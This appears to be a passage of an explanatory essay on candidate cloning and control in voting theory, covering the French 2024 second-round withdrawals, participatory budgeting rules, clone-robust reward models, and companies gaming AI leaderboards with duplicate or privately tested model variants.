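Under Condorcet voting, where only a Condorcet winner can win, Possible President is easy. For each potential nominee p, a computer only has to check whether every other party has someone whom p beats. Later results show that this ease doesn't extend to rules that also elect somebody when there is no Condorcet winner. Copeland's rule and maximin make the problem NP-complete, and Schlotter and Cechlárová determined in 2025 how many voters that takes:

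| Number of voters | Llull's rule | Copeland's rule | Maximin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | easy | NP-complete | easy |
| 3 | NP-complete | NP-complete | easy |
| 4 or more | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |

Llull's rule and Copeland's rule differ only in how they score head-to-head ties, so they are identical when the number of voters is odd. The hard cases in the table remain hard even if no party has more than two potential nominees.

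The number of parties matters more in practice. With six parties and five potential nominees each, there are only 15,625 possible ballots, so a computer can try them all. For maximin, Schlotter and Cechlárová found a method whose running time grows steeply only with the number of parties. For Copeland's rule with four or more voters, such a method probably doesn't exist, because the problem is W[1]-hard.

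Necessary President is easier under some rules. Cechlárová and Schlotter proved that it is easy for Borda, Copeland's rule and maximin, but coNP-complete for k-approval, veto and ranked pairs. It is easy under Borda for the same reason that blocking a candidate by adding spoilers is easy. Each party's choice affects the gap between p and a rival independently of the other parties' choices.

### The French withdrawals of 2024

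French legislative elections have two rounds. If nobody wins a constituency outright in the first, the top two candidates go on to the second, along with anyone else whose votes amount to at least 12.5% of registered voters. The candidate with the most votes then wins. Because turnout was high in 2024, three candidates qualified in 306 constituencies, compared with eight constituencies in 2022, according to Verfassungsblog's *France Legislative Elections and the Uncertain Path to 2027*.

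The far-right National Rally (RN) and its allies led the first round with about a third of the vote. The BBC's *French election candidates withdraw in bid to block far right* reports that the left-wing alliance told its third-placed candidates to step down where this would help a centrist beat the RN. President Macron's centrist coalition gave less clear instructions. Taiclet (2025), in *Parliamentary election in France, June-July 2024*, counts 210 withdrawals, including 125 from the left and 80 from the centre. Only 89 three-way contests remained.

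This resembles a chair deleting candidates, except that the candidates have to agree. Lang and colleagues call this consenting control. The first round also gave the candidates much of the information that the theory assumes they have.

The Somme 1 constituency in northern France shows how a withdrawal could decide a seat. In the first round, François Ruffin, of the left, trailed the RN's Nathalie Ribeiro Billet by 33.9% to 41.7%. The centrist Albane Branlant also qualified for the second round but withdrew. The French Interior Ministry's *Candidatures tour 2* lists five candidates in the first round and only Ruffin and Ribeiro Billet in the second, which Ruffin won with 52.9%.

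Ballots are secret, so nobody can follow individual voters from one round to the next. *Saddlepoint Monte Carlo and its Application to Exact Ecological Inference* (2024) estimates their movements from the totals at each polling station. In Somme 1, about 53% of Branlant's voters switched to Ruffin. Across 312 constituencies, the averages were as follows when the weaker of the two allies was absent from the second round:

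| Voters of the absent candidate | Share who voted for the remaining ally |
| --- | --- |
| Left, with a centrist remaining | 78% |
| Centre, with a left-winger remaining | 48% |

When the weaker candidate stayed in the race, far fewer voters switched, usually no more than a quarter. Branlant and the two minor candidates had only 24.4% between them, so if she had stayed in and a quarter of her voters had switched, Ruffin would have gained about six points at most. He was almost eight points behind, so her withdrawal probably won him the seat.

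The comparison with three-way contests may exaggerate the effect of withdrawing, since candidates may have stayed in mainly where the RN was less of a threat. But in one constituency, a candidate tried to withdraw and missed the deadline. An estimated 62% of that candidate's voters switched even though the candidate's name was still on the ballot, which suggests that voters were also responding to the candidate's wish to withdraw.

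Taiclet reports that in two-way contests with the RN that followed a withdrawal, centrists won 85 of 93 and the left won 51 of 79. The RN and its allies finished with 142 seats, short of the 289 needed for a majority.

We can't tell from seat projections how much of this was due to the withdrawals. On the night of the first round, Elabe's *Elections législatives 1er tour* (2024) projected 255 to 295 seats for the RN and its allies. After the withdrawals, Ipsos' *Elections législatives 2024* (2024) projected 175 to 205, still at least 33 more than they won. Some of the gap between the first projection and the result must therefore come from errors in predicting how people would vote.

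The results put a rough limit on the withdrawals' effect. The RN and its allies needed 147 more seats for a majority, and Taiclet counts 154 constituencies where an RN candidate led the first round and then lost. If the party could have gained seats only where it had led, the withdrawals alone would have had to decide nearly all of those contests to deny it a majority.

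## What changes when candidates are projects, texts or AI models?

Anyone can copy a budget proposal, a draft or a file in minutes, whereas a convincing near-copy of a politician has to be a real person willing to stand. Berker and colleagues imagine an organisation voting on drafts of its guiding principles, in which a member could submit a near-duplicate of one draft. They also mention public rankings of AI models, where a company could enter a second, slightly differently trained version of a model. The theory of cloning fits such cases better than political elections, although voters in them often approve options or compare two at a time instead of ranking them all.

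### Projects that compete for a budget

In participatory budgeting, a city lets its residents decide how to spend part of its money. Residents propose projects, each with a price, and then vote, usually by approving any number of them. Several projects can win as long as their total cost stays within the budget. Four rules for choosing them are:

- **Greedy approval** goes through the projects from most to fewest approvals and funds each one that the remaining money covers. Most cities use this rule.
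- **Greedy cost** does the same in order of approvals per unit of cost.
- **Phragmén's rule** gives every voter an imaginary account that fills at the same steady rate. As soon as a project's supporters can pay for it together, the rule funds it and empties their accounts.
- **Equal Shares** divides the budget equally among the voters at the start. In each round, it funds the project whose supporters can pay for it with the smallest fraction of the cost each.

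Suppose ten voters have a budget of four units and every project costs one unit. Six voters approve project a, the other four approve b, and the city funds both. Then a's proposer submits three copies, and the same six voters approve all four versions. Greedy approval now spends the whole budget on a and its copies, and b loses. Under Equal Shares, each voter gets 0.4 units, so a's supporters can afford two versions and b's supporters can still afford b. Phragmén's rule also funds b, as its second project. With a single winner, the copies would only have tied with a, but here they can take money from other projects.

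Faliszewski, Janeczko and colleagues (2026), in *Participatory Budgeting Project Strength via Candidate Control*, study a chair who adds or deletes projects. Their examples amount to the following election with a budget of two units:

| Project | Cost | Approvals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| c | 1 | 3 |
| d | 2 | 2 |
| p | 1 | 1 |

Greedy approval funds c, skips d because only one unit is left, and funds p. If the chair deletes c, d takes the whole budget and p loses. If c is instead a spoiler that is not yet on the ballot, the chair can make p win by adding it. Approval voting with fixed ballots and a single winner is immune to both kinds of control. The budget removes this immunity, because whether the city can afford d depends on whether c is on the ballot.

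### How hard it is to choose the projects

The table shows how hard it is to find a successful change. The results are the same for adding and deleting, and for helping a project and blocking it.

| Rule | All projects cost the same | Costs are moderate whole numbers | Costs can be any whole numbers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy approval | easy | easy | NP-complete |
| Greedy cost | easy | easy | NP-complete |
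| Phragmén | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Equal Shares | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |

The hardness proof for greedy approval needs only two voters, but it uses enormous prices. It starts from Exact Cover, the puzzle about triples, and turns each triple into a project whose cost, written in base 4, has a 1 in the places of its three elements and a 0 elsewhere. The chair's favourite, p, has a cost with a 1 in every place, which is about 1.5 quintillion units for 30 elements. The other projects use up the whole budget, so to fund p the chair must delete projects whose costs add up to exactly p's cost. If they add up to less, p is too expensive, and if they add up to more, the money goes to a more popular project that costs one unit more than p.

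With realistic prices, a computer can fill in a table with one row for each project and one column for each possible amount of money left. Each cell records the fewest deletions that leave this amount after the rule has dealt with that project. For 160 projects and a budget of 100,000 units, the table has 16 million cells, which a computer can fill in easily. Theorists call this case "costs in unary" because the running time may grow with the budget itself, not just with the number of digits needed to write it.

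This method doesn't work for Phragmén's rule, which depends on the voters' accounts as well as the city's remaining money. In the proof for deletion, p, the project the chair wants funded, has one supporter and can be funded only at time 1. Many rival projects also have one supporter each, reach their price at time 1 and win ties against p. The chair can stop a rival only by leaving on the ballot a popular project that empties the account of the rival's supporter before then. The popular projects stand for triples, so the ones left on the ballot have to cover every element.

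### How close a losing project came

Faliszewski and colleagues also use deletion for a harmless purpose. The organisers of a vote can tell a losing proposer how many other projects would have had to drop out for theirs to win. A smaller number means the project came closer to winning.

They tested this on 543 real elections from the Pabulib database, the largest of which had 160 projects and 90,494 voters. For each rule, they removed every possible set of up to three projects and recounted the votes.

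| Rule | Losing projects | Share that win after at most three deletions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy approval | 10,531 | 47% |
| Phragmén | 6,004 | 43% |
| Equal Shares | 7,412 | 40% |
| Greedy cost | 5,771 | 37% |

For most of these projects, deleting one other project was enough to get them funded. That may only mean that one expensive winner had used up the money, and Faliszewski and colleagues call the count of deletions overly simplistic. They therefore also look for the cheapest set of projects whose removal would get a loser funded. In Warsaw's 2023 citywide vote, some losers needed an expensive project to be removed, while others would have won after the removal of fairly cheap ones.

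Another measure identifies a losing project's rivals. It gives the probability that the project wins when a particular rival and two other randomly chosen projects are removed. In the Warsaw district of Ursynów in 2019, project 1806 had almost no chance under greedy approval unless project 210 was removed. Under Phragmén's rule, project 1432, which also lost, was a stronger rival to project 1490 than most of the winners were. Removing project 1432 alone would change nothing, but if other projects were removed, it could be funded with the money they freed.

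The deletion measures correlate only moderately (0.29 to 0.56) with two older measures, one of how much cheaper a project would have had to be and the other of how many more supporters it needed. Proposers can therefore learn something new from the deletion measures, though the older ones may be more useful in practice, since a proposer can cut costs or campaign harder but can't make a rival drop out.

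Trying every set of deletions for Phragmén's rule took 38,000 hours of processor time. For the two greedy rules, the table method found the best deletions for every losing project in less than 51 minutes. So the NP-hardness of greedy approval would barely protect a real city from a chair who knew the ballots.

Schierreich and Sornat (2026), in *Algorithms for Candidate Control in Greedy Participatory Budgeting Rules*, look for methods that also work with very large prices. Limiting the number of deletions isn't enough, because the problem is still W[1]-hard. It becomes fixed-parameter tractable if there are also few different prices, which they think is realistic because proposers often choose round numbers or the maximum allowed. If the remaining budget covers several projects of the same price, it doesn't matter which of them the chair deletes. Once the budget can't cover one project at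 a given price, it can't cover any later project at that price. The method therefore only has to decide how many projects of each price to delete between the few points where a price becomes unaffordable.

If P and NP differ, no polynomial-time approximation method can guarantee a list of deletions much better than removing nearly every project. The proof again uses prices in base 4, so it doesn't affect the table method for ordinary budgets. Schierreich and Sornat leave open whether similar exact methods exist for Phragmén's rule and Equal Shares.

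### Duplicate answers in training data

Developers train language models partly on human preferences. Annotators compare two answers to the same prompt, and a *reward model* learns to give each answer a score. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability that answer x beats answer y is

e^r(x) / (e^r(x) + e^r(y)),

where r(x) and r(y) are their scores. The standard method chooses the scores that best fit the comparisons, with a penalty for extreme values.

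*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that duplicate answers can distort these scores. If annotators compare every pair equally often, the scores rank answers by average win rate, as the Borda rule does, so copies can cause teaming.

For example, suppose 20 annotators judge three descriptions of Paris, one about romance, one about art and one about food. Seven prefer romance to art to food, five prefer romance to food to art, and eight prefer art to food to romance. Romance beats each of the others 60% of the time, and art beats food 75% of the time. The table shows the effect of adding an exact copy of the food answer, assuming the copy beats the original half the time.

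| Answer | Average win rate with three answers | With a copy of the food answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Romance | 60% | 60% |
| Art | 57.5% | 63.3% |
| Food | 32.5% | 38.3% |

Art overtakes romance because it now has two easy opponents instead of one, even though no annotator has changed their mind. If the copy and the original each counted half, the averages for romance and art would go back to 60% and 57.5%.

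Procaccia and colleagues generalise this idea to answers that are merely similar. They represent each answer as a point in space, with similar texts close together. A method is *robust to approximate clones* if, for any tolerance, there is a distance such that adding an answer within that distance of an existing one changes no existing score by more than the tolerance and gives the new answer a score within the tolerance of its neighbour's. This is stricter than Tideman's condition for elections, which protects only the winner. The standard method does not meet this stricter condition.

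Their solution weights each answer by the share of the space that is closer to it than to any other answer. Take a square with sides of length 1 and answers at three of its corners:

| Answer's position | Weight before | Weight after adding (0.9, 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9, 1) | – | 0.395 |

The near-copy takes nearly all of the original's weight, but together they have 0.42, not much more than the 0.375 the original had alone. The other two answers lose little. The weighted method multiplies the weights of the two answers in each comparison, and Procaccia and colleagues prove that it is robust to approximate clones.

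The proof assumes that annotators' opinions change gradually as answers become less similar, and that the data contain the true win rate for every pair. In practice, annotators often see each generated answer in only one comparison. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar answers first, but copies could then exist among the groups. The guarantee also applies only to copies that are close enough, and how close depends on the tolerance.

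Robust scores can still be inaccurate. Procaccia and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average of the annotators' true scores, even with only two annotators and unlimited data.

Procaccia and colleagues tested their weighted method on descriptions of Paris written by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, which also played annotators with different tastes. With the standard method, descriptions of romance scored highest at first, but descriptions of art did after near-copies were added. With the weighted method, the scores barely changed. This shows that the problem can occur with realistic text, but the researchers built the example to show it and don't claim to know how common near-copies are in real training data.

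### Copies in rankings of AI models

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website that ranks AI models by public vote. As *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes, a visitor writes a prompt, gets answers from two models and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". The platform chooses which models appear and reveals their names only after the vote. It ranks the models by Bradley–Terry scores fitted to the votes.

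If the Bradley–Terry model is exactly right and all users share the same view of each AI model's quality, a copy can't split the original's votes, since each vote compares only two models. With unlimited votes, a copy wouldn't change the order of the other models either. But real rankings use a limited number of votes, so scores depend partly on chance, and each added copy is another chance to get a score that is too high.

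In March 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues entered the same model twice without telling the platform, as they report in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models in between. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

If ten companies each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them enters five copies, its chance rises to 5/14, or 36%. This example follows a formula in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026), which calls the extra chances a "lottery ticket" effect. A copy also slightly changes the other models' scores, because it is a new opponent for each of them. This can help or hurt the company, but the effect shrinks as votes accumulate. Hays and colleagues prove that, with enough models and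 enough votes per pair, a company benefits from entering another copy of any model that has a real but uncertain chance of coming first.

To estimate the size of the gain, they treated Arena's published scores on 1 January 2026 as the models' true qualities and simulated new votes. In the rankings for coding, expert prompts and longer conversations, where each pair of models had fewer than 30 votes on average, adding a single copy raised some models by about eight places. The gains were much smaller in the main text ranking, which had more votes per pair. The best models gained almost nothing, partly because they had little room to rise.

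These simulations favour the existing system because they assume that users agree. If users' tastes differ, a copy can change the order of other models even with unlimited votes, as the copied food answer did.

Hays and colleagues propose that each company rank its own models before the votes come in. The platform would then lower any model's score to that of the lowest-scoring model its company ranked above it. If Singh and colleagues had ranked the copy that scored 1,052 first, the other copy's score would have fallen from 1,069 to 1,052. Since a company can't know in advance which copy will be lucky, a second copy would no longer give it an extra chance at a high score. In the simulations, the average gain from copying was close to zero, although some models still rose by up to two places.

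Hays and colleagues acknowledge that a company could get around this remedy on a live site. It could enter one copy, wait for its score, then enter another and rank it above the first, repeating this until one did well.

### Publishing only the best variant

A company can also benefit from luck without having two entries in the public ranking, by testing many variants privately and publishing only the one with the highest score. Singh and colleagues found that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena shortly before it released Llama 4. Rules against duplicate entries wouldn't catch this, because only one of the variants appears in the ranking.

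The published score is then too high on average, since it is the largest of several noisy estimates. But part of the gain may be deserved, because if the variants really differ, testing helps the company find a better model. Singh and colleagues also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, but we can't tell from those two scores alone how much of the gap was luck.

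Researchers disagree about how much luck adds. Singh and colleagues give two incompatible figures for the gain in their simulation, about 100 points from testing ten variants and about 50 from testing 20. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical rebuttal, objects that the simulation drew scores from a bell curve instead of fitting the Bradley–Terry model, so its result depended on the spread chosen for the curve. In the rebuttal's own simulation, testing 50 identical variants made a negligible difference.

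If the margins of error are 95% intervals, each score has a standard error of about 10 points, so the best of 27 identical variants would score about 20 points too high on average. That is far less than 100 points, but the 17-point gap between the identical copies was enough for the higher-scoring one to pass four models.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena says that the bias disappears quickly as new votes arrive, and that all companies may test several variants before release. Under its earlier policy, a model could enter the ranking after 2,000 votes, including those cast during testing. After 6,000 more votes, luck in the first 2,000 would affect the model's score only about a quarter as much. Hays and colleagues point out that discarding the test votes would remove this advantage from the start.

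### Duplicate prompts

Users' prompts can be redundant too. If many people ask similar coding questions, a model that is good at coding rises in the ranking. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a ranking should ignore redundant prompts as well as redundant models. It notes that this departs from social choice theory, in which every vote counts even if many voters agree. In *Deviation Ratings*, Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025) propose a rating method based on game theory that treats models and prompts as moves in a game. Adding a copy of a model or prompt doesn't change the ratings.

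Whether a ranking should ignore repeated prompts depends on its purpose. Ignoring them would stop a company from raising its model's rank by flooding the site with questions the model answers well. But a reader who wants to know which model most people prefer for everyday questions needs a ranking that gives common questions more weight.
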